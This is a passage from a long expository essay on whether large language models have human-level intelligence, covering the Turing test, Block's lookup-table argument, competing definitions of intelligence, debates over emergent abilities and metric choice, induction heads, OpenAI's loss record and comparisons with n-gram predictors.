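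Turing wanted this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, explains that Turing did not want to settle the matter by the ordinary use of "machine" and "think", since that would require an opinion survey. Turing predicted that ordinary use would change by the end of the twentieth century, and that people would then speak of thinking machines without expecting anyone to object.

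Turing also anticipated the complaint about parrots. He compared his game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner can ask follow-up questions, so a conversation's value as evidence depends on who is asking. Rapaport takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An expert who hunts for gaps may learn much more about a machine's limits than a user who chats about holiday plans.

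### Chen and colleagues' three tiers of evidence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* article that Vannacci answered, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (February 2026) argue that the machines Turing imagined have arrived. The four work in philosophy of science, machine learning, linguistics and AI ethics. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads, and they see no reason to treat machines differently.

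This is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to get from a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray to pneumonia. No single symptom proves the diagnosis, but together they make the alternatives unlikely. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers into which the four researchers sort their evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
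- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They conclude that the best LLMs meet the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any human meets it and we still call humans intelligent. They also reject demands for perfection, mastery of every field or a brain-like design. The article appeared before AI systems proved several famous conjectures in the autumn of 2026, so its case for the upper tiers would be stronger today.

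The tiers also contain a reply to the charge that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training data. Johnson takes that charge to imply that LLMs must fail on truly new problems. Olympiad organisers write new problems every year, so a gold medal is evidence against it. A critic can answer that interpolating between old problems is enough to solve the new ones, but that is hard to test. If the examples are the numbers from 3 to 8, then 5 lies between them and 12 does not. Describing text takes thousands of numbers, and in that many dimensions almost every new case lies outside the region that the examples enclose. One of Raphaël Millière's co-authors makes this point in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), and would rather ask whether a model carries out a recognisable algorithm or uses a world model.

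Chen and colleagues write that to have a world model, a system only needs to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. By this definition, a language model that correctly predicts that a glass would have survived a fall onto a pillow has, to that extent, a model of glasses. Ali Hasan, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that this ignores Searle's Chinese Room, where a person with the right rulebook could also answer questions about glasses and pillows. Hasan is right that the definition assumes giving the right answers is enough, which Searle denied.

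### A machine that only looks up its replies

The strongest objection to judging intelligence by performance came from Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first revised Turing's test so that he could argue against the strongest version of it. Because human judges can be too gullible or too prejudiced, he replaced them with a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible reply to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He then described a machine, now called Blockhead, that meets this definition but has no intelligence.

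1. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. For consistency, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. They store these conversations in the machine. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the second sentence.
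4. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is over.

The machine converses as well as Aunt Bertha does on any subject, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

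Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, but not that intelligent beings must work as people do. If we met Martians who wrote good novels and ran sensible businesses, it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent because their minds used different methods. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing good answers.

### Why the table's size matters

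Block discusses the obvious practical objection. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation has room for 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition he attacks is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and one imaginable counterexample refutes such a claim, just as one imaginable married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor".

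That reply succeeds against the definition, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether an actual machine is intelligent. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that does well in his game in the actual world thinks, so a machine that can't exist there is not a counterexample. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports their argument along with a related proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek to add a size limit to the test. A reasonably small program that converses well must have compressed its information about the world, which a table of conversations does not do.

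An LLM is such a program, since it is far too small to contain a table of replies. But Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics who commented on the *Nature* article, writes on Daily Nous that LLMs prove an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs doesn't have to be bigger than the universe. LLMs prove this only if we already know that they are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

McDermott even doubts that the table machine is as stupid as it looks. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its results in advance. For example, a routine that adds two single digits can be replaced by a table of 100 sums. In principle, someone could do the same with a program that models a human mind, by running it on every possible conversation and storing its replies. No team of people would have to think them up. If the original program was intelligent, McDermott argues, we can't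 simply assume that its stored version is not. Many readers will still side with Block, since looking up a sum is not adding. But even they can agree that somebody or something had to do the thinking before the table existed. When a system gives a good answer that no one has written down before, we can't credit the answer to someone who worked it out earlier, as we could with Aunt Bertha or the grandmaster.

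### Which performances count as evidence

Maudlin's second argument doesn't depend on an impossible machine. You can usually tell at a glance that the apples in a grocery shop grew on trees. If you learned that engineers had spent years making convincing fake apples, and that the shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, he argues, good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in a person, and would be in an alien that had evolved, but is weaker evidence in a machine built to produce human-sounding text. Chen and colleagues regard different standards for people and machines as bias. Maudlin replies that it would be a mistake to ignore relevant information.

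Maudlin is right, but how much this weakens the evidence depends on the performance. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between how likely an intelligent system would be to produce the result and how likely a mere imitator would be. To take invented figures, suppose an intelligent system would write a fluent essay 90% of the time and an imitator 80% of the time. The ratio is 1.125, so the essay is very weak evidence of intelligence. If an intelligent system would solve a hard new problem 50% of the time and an imitator 1% of the time, the ratio is 50, and a correct solution is much stronger evidence. Someone can therefore agree with Maudlin about sonnets and small talk and still find other results persuasive.

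*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* article by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, offers evidence that similar outputs can come from different processes. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In one experiment, people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same classifications but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident verdict even if the material described the matter as uncertain.

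This is a good reason to distrust a test that records only final answers, but a weaker reason to distrust performance in general. Overconfidence is part of how a system performs, and the researchers found it by giving the models more revealing cases. They also warn that companies train models on material close to the benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them, but better tests can deal with that too. Before the autumn's results, Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discounted the early AI solutions to open mathematical problems as fast recombination of existing techniques.

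### What different definitions require

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the main problem is the question the *Nature* article asks. He describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", and the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a collection for one thing. He therefore answers the title question with yes in a sense, no in a sense, and it's complicated. He also objects to moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for superintelligence and associate with science-fiction androids. Intelligent people may disagree completely about the same chatbot because they are applying different definitions.

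The most general definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, a maze or anything else that responds to the agent's actions and gives it a reward. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

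V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most, but an agent needs to do well in very many environments to get a high score.

In an example with only three environments, of complexity 1, 2 and 3 bits, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward in the second environment and nothing in the others scores 0.25, while a generalist that earns half the possible reward in all three scores 0.44. The formula thus captures Descartes's idea that breadth matters more than excellence at one task, and it explains why a pocket calculator gets a low score. But nobody can compute any agent's true score, because there is no general method for finding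 the shortest program that describes an environment. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so a large enough table of good moves would score as well as an agent that thinks.

One commenter on Leiter Reports complains that comparisons of this sort ignore resources. An LLM has more data, memory and energy than any person, so calling its results intelligence is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a related concern into a definition in 2019. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, success at a task counts for

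difficulty of generalising to the task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two people reach the same standard at a card game, one after three rounds and the other after 300, they have equal skill but the first has shown more intelligence. Chollet also designed ARC, a test made of small puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers is little help.

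Chen and colleagues reject efficiency as a requirement. In their view, a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of the players' chess, but Chollet would ask which player is likely to learn a new game faster. The disagreement matters a great deal for LLMs, which are trained on far more text than any child hears, though it matters less for assessing what they can do after training.

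Other definitions of intelligence require more than performance. Robotics researchers at Brown University (2026) call LLMs sophisticated "calculators" for words and think they lack real intelligence despite their fluency. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the opposite view, that performance is enough, to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. Gilestro, who studies insect cognition, defends a functional definition in *The Mimicry Trap* and asks critics to state exactly which further property they require and what evidence would bear on it.

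It is difficult to check whether a chatbot is conscious. Developers have trained many chatbots to deny that they are, so their denials are not evidence, and claims to be conscious wouldn't be either. It is easier to check whether a system has a body, but people disagree about why that should matter. Chen and colleagues argue against requiring a body by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary bodiless alien that we know only by radio. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that the serious version of the requirement is about adapting to feedback from one's surroundings, which Hawking did all his life. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and corrects its code also gets this kind of feedback, though from a much narrower environment.

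Conner thinks general intelligence may also require forming new goals. The *Nature* article compares LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer correctly when someone asked. Whether answering correctly is enough depends on how much of ordinary intelligence consists of noticing which questions to ask.

The answer also depends on which system is being judged. Gilestro makes the strongest claims for agents, which combine a model with tools, memory and a planning loop, and hardly any for base models, which have no goals of their own. The table applies each definition to three systems.

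| What the definition requires | Phone keyboard | Base model | Current agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Almost none | Little on its own, since it pursues no goals | Much more, but no one can compute the score |
| Efficient learning of new skills (Chollet) | Almost none | Some, from examples in the prompt | More, with a large deduction for training data |
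| Most human cognitive tasks, done well | No | Not reliably | Yes, if physical skills don't count |
| The right kind of inner processing | No | Depends on what researchers find inside | Depends on what researchers find inside |
| Consciousness | No, by almost any account | No agreed test | No agreed test |
| A body | No | No | Only if it controls a robot |

The keyboard is not intelligent under any of the six definitions. The agent gets a substantial score on the two that measure performance by degree, and it counts as intelligent under a third. Whether it meets the other three depends on facts that can't be learned from conversation alone.

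### The AI effect

People also stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Historians and practitioners of AI call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

Gilestro sees the same pattern in the study of animals. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved, so they had learned more than a sequence of movements. Sceptics still attribute such findings to reflexes. To separate reasonable doubt from doubt that nothing could change, Gilestro asks sceptics to say what a machine would have to do to convince them. Their answer must describe a test that someone could run, apply equally to people and animals, and be fixed before the result is known.

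Changing the criteria is sometimes fair, however. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Then programs did it by searching through huge numbers of positions, which showed that chess didn't require general intelligence. A task is a good test of intelligence only as long as there is no other practical way to do it.

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard for intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who claim it has arrived have lowered the standard to high benchmark scores. Gilestro's requirement to fix the criterion in advance would also stop optimists from choosing a definition that the latest model happens to meet.

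### Bender's objection to the term

Emily Bender (2026) would drop the term "artificial intelligence" altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that it has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Today it covers programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. Most of these are separate systems built for separate purposes, but the shared name suggests one flexible system that can do all of this. Defining the term by comparison with people doesn't help, in her view, because human "intelligence" is itself ill-defined, and the concept owes much to race science and the belief that a single number can rank people's minds.

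The first part of this is a sound warning against crediting chatbots with what protein-folding programs achieve. It has less force against a single LLM that translates, writes code, solves mathematical problems and explains a tax form, because one system has all these abilities, rather than several programs sharing a label. The second part matches Magnus's view that intelligence is not one thing. If that view is right, it makes sense to replace "Is it intelligent?" with narrower questions, such as whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game from its rules or notice when it doesn't know an answer.

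Bender doubts that benchmarks can answer even these narrower questions. A score shows how a system did on a finite set of questions, but calling the result "reasoning" requires an explanation of how the system produced its answers. Turing also gave up the general question, but he thought a searching conversation was a good enough substitute. Bender thinks readers imagine the mind behind a text, so she doesn't accept convincing conversation as evidence of one.

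## Whether new abilities appeared gradually or suddenly

Few people would call a bigram model intelligent, but many now say that LLMs are. If both judgments are right, something important changed in between, and a sudden jump in ability might show where. In 2022 a group of researchers reported many such jumps. Others replied that most of them came from the way researchers had scored the tests. Both sides were partly right, but neither gradual nor sudden progress settles whether LLMs became a different kind of thing, because a system can slowly become something quite new and a test score can jump when little has changed inside the model.

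### Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3 could learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. After "cold: hot, tall: short, early:", a model with this ability continues with "late", even though the prompt doesn't mention opposites. Unlike training, in-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters. The examples are part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, and they have no effect once they leave the context.

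OpenAI tested GPT-3 with ten sets of arithmetic problems in ordinary English. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, the largest version reliably added and subtracted two-digit numbers, was usually right with three digits, and got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. It did best with several worked examples in the prompt but solved a fair number of problems with none. Smaller versions did far worse. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites the results for three-digit addition: 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. OpenAI had no version between the last two, so these figures can't show whether accuracy jumped or rose steadily as the model grew thirteenfold.

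In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of in-context learning to a mechanism they named the induction head. (A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.) Suppose a story introduces Ada Brenwick, a name absent from the training data, and the model has just read "Ada" for the second time. If each name is a single token, the mechanism works like this:

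1. In an earlier layer, another head has added to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Brenwick" therefore records that it came after "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches the context for a vector with that record and finds "Brenwick".
3. It raises the probability of "Brenwick" as the next token.

This also works with random strings of tokens, so the model can't be relying on how often the tokens occurred together in its training text.

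Induction heads formed during a short stretch early in training, and models became much better at using their context at the same time. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by how much easier the 500th token of a text was to predict than the 50th. Induction heads need one layer to pass information to another, so networks with only one layer can't form them, and those networks never showed the sudden improvement. In small networks, switching off the induction heads removed most of the ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

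Copying a surname is also much simpler than recognising that a task is about opposites, though some of the same induction heads matched words with similar roles instead of identical ones. Induction heads don't explain why GPT-3 could add when its smaller versions couldn't, since even a two-layer network can form them.

A table of counts from the training data cannot complete "Ada Brenwick". A defender of the continuity claim might cite the "cache" models that speech researchers had built by 1990, which raised the probability of recently used words. But engineers added that feature deliberately, whereas induction heads formed during ordinary training on next-token prediction.

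### Jumps that depend on the scoring

Wei, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that making models larger might produce more of them. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* reports that perplexity improved predictably over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, while accuracy on multi-digit addition stayed close to random guessing from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply.

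Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way a test is scored can make gradual improvement look sudden. Arithmetic tests usually give a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens, and a model independently gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

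| Accuracy per token | Chance of ten correct tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When an answer is ten tokens (words or parts of words) long and every token must be right, steady improvement can look sudden. As a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.50 to 0.80, its score rises only from about 0% to 11%. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 then raises the score from 35% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for partly correct sums, the improvement looked gradual. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that the mirage of sudden improvement "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

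An all-or-nothing score may be the best measure of whether a model has mastered addition, because a sum with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that the choice of metric depends on what counts as mastering the task. But Schaeffer and colleagues were right that such a score is a poor way to detect a sudden change in the model itself.

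### Jumps that remained

Later studies found some jumps that partial credit does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared test results with models' loss instead of their size. On two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, models began to improve only after their loss fell below a certain level.

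Du and colleagues then replaced right-or-wrong marking with two graded measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. With four options, an even guess scores 0.75, while assigning 0.7 to the correct answer and 0.1 to each of the others scores 0.12. Both measures had the same turning point as accuracy. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

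Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly also depends on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small networks repeatedly from different random starting points and tested them on longer additions than they had practised. The results fell into two clusters, even when each network was scored by its worst loss on any single token, a continuous measure. A larger network may just be more likely to land in the successful cluster. If so, researchers who train only one network of each size would see a sudden jump where the average over many networks rises gradually.

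Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, list tasks where they think performance still jumps when the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table. They also criticise the method that Schaeffer and colleagues used to argue that jumps are rare. The method divides the total gain by the typical gain from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the typical gain is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is below the cutoff for a jump, even though the last step is a gain of 70 points.

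Sheng Lu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the supposedly emergent abilities combine in-context learning with memory and knowledge of language. This makes the abilities less mysterious, but models still have to acquire in-context learning, and small networks acquire much of it abruptly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar reorganisation, in which several continuous measures, including the length of the words a network produced, shifted at the same point in training. The best evidence of sudden change inside models therefore comes from networks much too small to hold a conversation.

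### OpenAI's loss record

The most informative public record for the largest models is the one OpenAI released on November 22, 2026, with the post in which Pachocki argued that prediction is the source of AI's intelligence. The record gives the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on a fixed sample of its own program code that it had kept out of training. OpenAI staff said in a discussion quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* that this is a good test because the code has never been public, so a model can't have memorised it from the web.

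The losses below are OpenAI's, as given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that they use natural logarithms, so perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The last column is 1 divided by the perplexity, which is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

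| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.70 to 0.68, where the average probability would be close to 50%.

Cotra and colleagues calculated the sevenfold acceleration for the AI evaluation organisation METR by fitting two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the ratio anywhere between four and ten, depending on the fit.

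The data have weaknesses too. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also switched to a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to guess. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, newer models look worse than they should, and some of the flat stretch before 2026 hides real progress. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would improve their results on a test made of code. But when Ivanov compared open-weight models, he got similar results whether he measured perplexity on code or on web pages.

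The acceleration may have an ordinary cause. On the forum LessWrong, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems and then caught up quickly. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks any other explanation has to do better. Either way, the sevenfold figure compares yearly rates of progress, so it doesn't show whether the models changed in kind.

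If falling loss had turned the models into something new, one would also expect their measured abilities to have started improving faster in early 2026. METR found no such change in two indexes that combine the results of many benchmarks. One of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), did start rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models while OpenAI's loss was hardly changing. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up about a year later.

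Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps and undergo much more reinforcement learning. It found the acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a test in which models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. In December 2026, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, which would let benchmark results rise while loss stays the same.

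Anthropic's record also supports a distinction between loss and ability. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains in capability but almost no change in loss, Techkoll reports. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies use different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

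### How loss can fall smoothly while abilities jump

A single new skill, such as naming the culprit in Sutskever's detective novel, barely changes a loss averaged over every token. If a model learns thousands of skills at different times, the average loss falls smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly.

Long tasks produce jumps because they magnify small improvements. A proof with 100 steps is correct only if every step is. If each step is 99% reliable, the whole proof succeeds 37% of the time, and raising that reliability to 99.9% makes it succeed 90% of the time. Automatic checking magnifies improvements further, since a developer can let a model try repeatedly and keep any proof that passes. A model that succeeds once in a million tries has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof in 1,000 independent attempts, while one that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance.

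Something like this may have happened to the model with a loss of 0.76, whose base model was only moderately better than GPT-4 at predicting code. This doesn't show that models become capable of advanced mathematics at a loss of 0.76, because the models in OpenAI's record also differ in their later training. Pachocki also notes that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

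Broad measures of ability can be as smooth as loss. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from the base model's loss and the release date, using a linear formula that accounted for 90% of the variation. But the index combines many benchmarks, so jumps on single tasks could cancel out, much as they do in the loss. Loss can even be a terrible guide to ability in principle. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

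### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* connects the idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson accepted that everything consists of particles that obey a few basic laws, but he denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large collections of particles behave. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and that describing them takes new concepts, so psychology isn't just applied biology, and biology isn't just applied chemistry.

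People who call an LLM a bigger autocomplete are saying that it differs from autocomplete only in having more parameters. Anderson's essay "More Is Different" is a good reason not to infer the nature of the whole system from the simplicity of each step. But larger systems don't always have new properties, since adding sand to a heap, for example, usually just makes the heap bigger.

Krakauer and colleagues propose a stricter test. They think that most discussions of LLMs have missed Anderson's point, which was about new descriptions and not about surprise or speed. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without tracking a single molecule. In their view, a claim of emergence needs at least a simpler description of this sort that still predicts what the system will do. They list five conditions, some of which must hold:

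- **Scaling:** adding components produces a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better.
- **Novel bases:** it discovers a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
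- **Generalization:** what it acquires for one task helps it with different ones.

Only one of the five involves sudden change, and even there, sudden change isn't enough to show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last piece is in place. Its performance jumps from zero to perfect, but nobody would call that emergence. They are also wary of calling an LLM's abilities emergent because, unlike water, which freezes without being trained to, an LLM has every parameter adjusted to fit an enormous amount of human text. The more knowledge that text already contains, the less surprising the model's abilities are.

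In 2025, some researchers judged the evidence for emergent abilities in LLMs to be provocative but incomplete, partly because no one had ruled out that the models were using memorised answers or shortcuts. The 2026 results remove much of that doubt for mathematics, since a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't yet exist. But they don't show whether a new internal organisation produced the proofs.

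Krakauer and colleagues regard intelligence as doing more with less, so they would not count even a truly emergent ability as a sign of it. A calculator is highly capable but can't adapt its rules for one kind of problem to another, while a good mathematician explains many things with a few ideas. They add that a person can learn from a sentence or two what a monkey learns only through long training, and that no one has demonstrated this in an LLM.

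In-context learning looks like a counterexample, since a short instruction can immediately change how a model handles a task. One could reply that the instruction has no lasting effect on the model, and that a model needs vast amounts of training before it can follow one. The disagreement would then be about efficiency again, which Chollet includes in his definition of intelligence and Chen and colleagues do not.

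A new ability can reasonably be called different in kind if it comes from a new mechanism inside the model, one that someone can describe briefly and use to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar input. The improvement should also hold up under a change of metric and a change of prompt, which are two of the checks that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends for any claim of emergence. Induction heads meet this standard in small networks. They find the previous time the current token occurred and copy what followed it. That description correctly predicts what the network does with random strings, and it was false of the same network earlier in training. A network with induction heads differs in kind from a table of counts, although it is still a next-token predictor and no one would call it intelligent.

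The loss record can't establish anything similar for the reasoning of current models, because two models with equal loss may work in different ways. Benchmark scores can't either, since the same answer may come from a general method or from a collection of special cases. To find out which, researchers have to trace the steps a model takes to reach particular answers.

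## What happens inside a model when it picks the next word

If an LLM is a larger autocomplete, it should predict words by the kind of counting that earlier predictors used, or something close to it. To check this, some researchers have compared a model's predictions with word counts from its training text. Others have examined the numbers inside a network while it runs, and changed them to see how its output changes.

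### How often word counts give the same answer

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained one transformer on simple children's stories and a larger one on Wikipedia, then counted short token sequences in the same texts and built 378 prediction rules from the counts. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and can keep a token, skip it or treat it as a wildcard. To predict the word after "the tired dog", one rule uses counts of what followed "the tired dog" in the texts, another uses what followed "the dog", and a third uses what followed "the", any word, and "dog".

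For each token in a set of new texts, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's top prediction matched the transformer's for 79% of tokens in the stories and 68% in Wikipedia.

These figures overstate how well the rules predict the transformer's output, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, and with hundreds to choose from, one will often match. A working predictor has to choose its rule in advance. Stupid Backoff, for instance, always uses the longest sequence that occurs in the training text. Choosing this way lowers the agreement to 57% and 44%.

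| How the rule is chosen | Agreement, stories | Agreement, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| In advance: the longest matching sequence | 57% | 44% |
| In hindsight: any number of the last seven tokens | 65% | 53% |
| In hindsight, with skipped tokens allowed | 71% | 59% |
| In hindsight, with skipped tokens and wildcards allowed | 79% | 68% |

Nguyen accepts that the rules describe the transformer's predictions without explaining them, since the rules don't determine which one will fit the next prediction. Nguyen also trained five copies of the story model, differing only in the order of their training data. Where the copies agreed, some rule usually fitted well, even if the context was rare. Many of the poorly matched predictions were ones on which the copies disagreed, so a poor match partly reflects chance in training and doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction took more thought.

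Seven tokens is a short context, and *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes the limit. Its program finds the longest stretch of text at the end of a prompt that also occurs in its data, and predicts whatever came next there. It uses a sorted index of every position in the data, rather like a dictionary, instead of a table of counts. It can search 5 trillion tokens in a fraction of a second.

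The researchers measured Infini-gram's accuracy using a smaller collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped with the test texts. It gave the right next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences. It was good at finishing words and phrases, such as the rest of "hippopotamus" or the "College" in "Trinity College", but weak where the next token depended on a fact, as at the start of a person's name.

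Even with hundreds of billions of tokens to search, the longest match was no more than six tokens in about half of the cases.

Infini-gram comes close to the experiment that Shalizi proposed, in which an old method gets as much text as an LLM. It can't settle the question about loss, because it gives many continuations a probability of zero, which can make its perplexity infinite. But Liu and colleagues mixed its predictions with those of Llama 2, an LLM with 70 billion parameters. When infini-gram had 1.8 trillion tokens to search, the mixture had a perplexity of 3.95, compared with 4.65 for Llama alone. The two systems must be good at predicting partly different tokens, since combining identical predictions would change nothing. Early tests suggested that the mixture was no better at writing, and could be worse, because infini-gram sometimes predicted a completely irrelevant token and the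 text went off topic.

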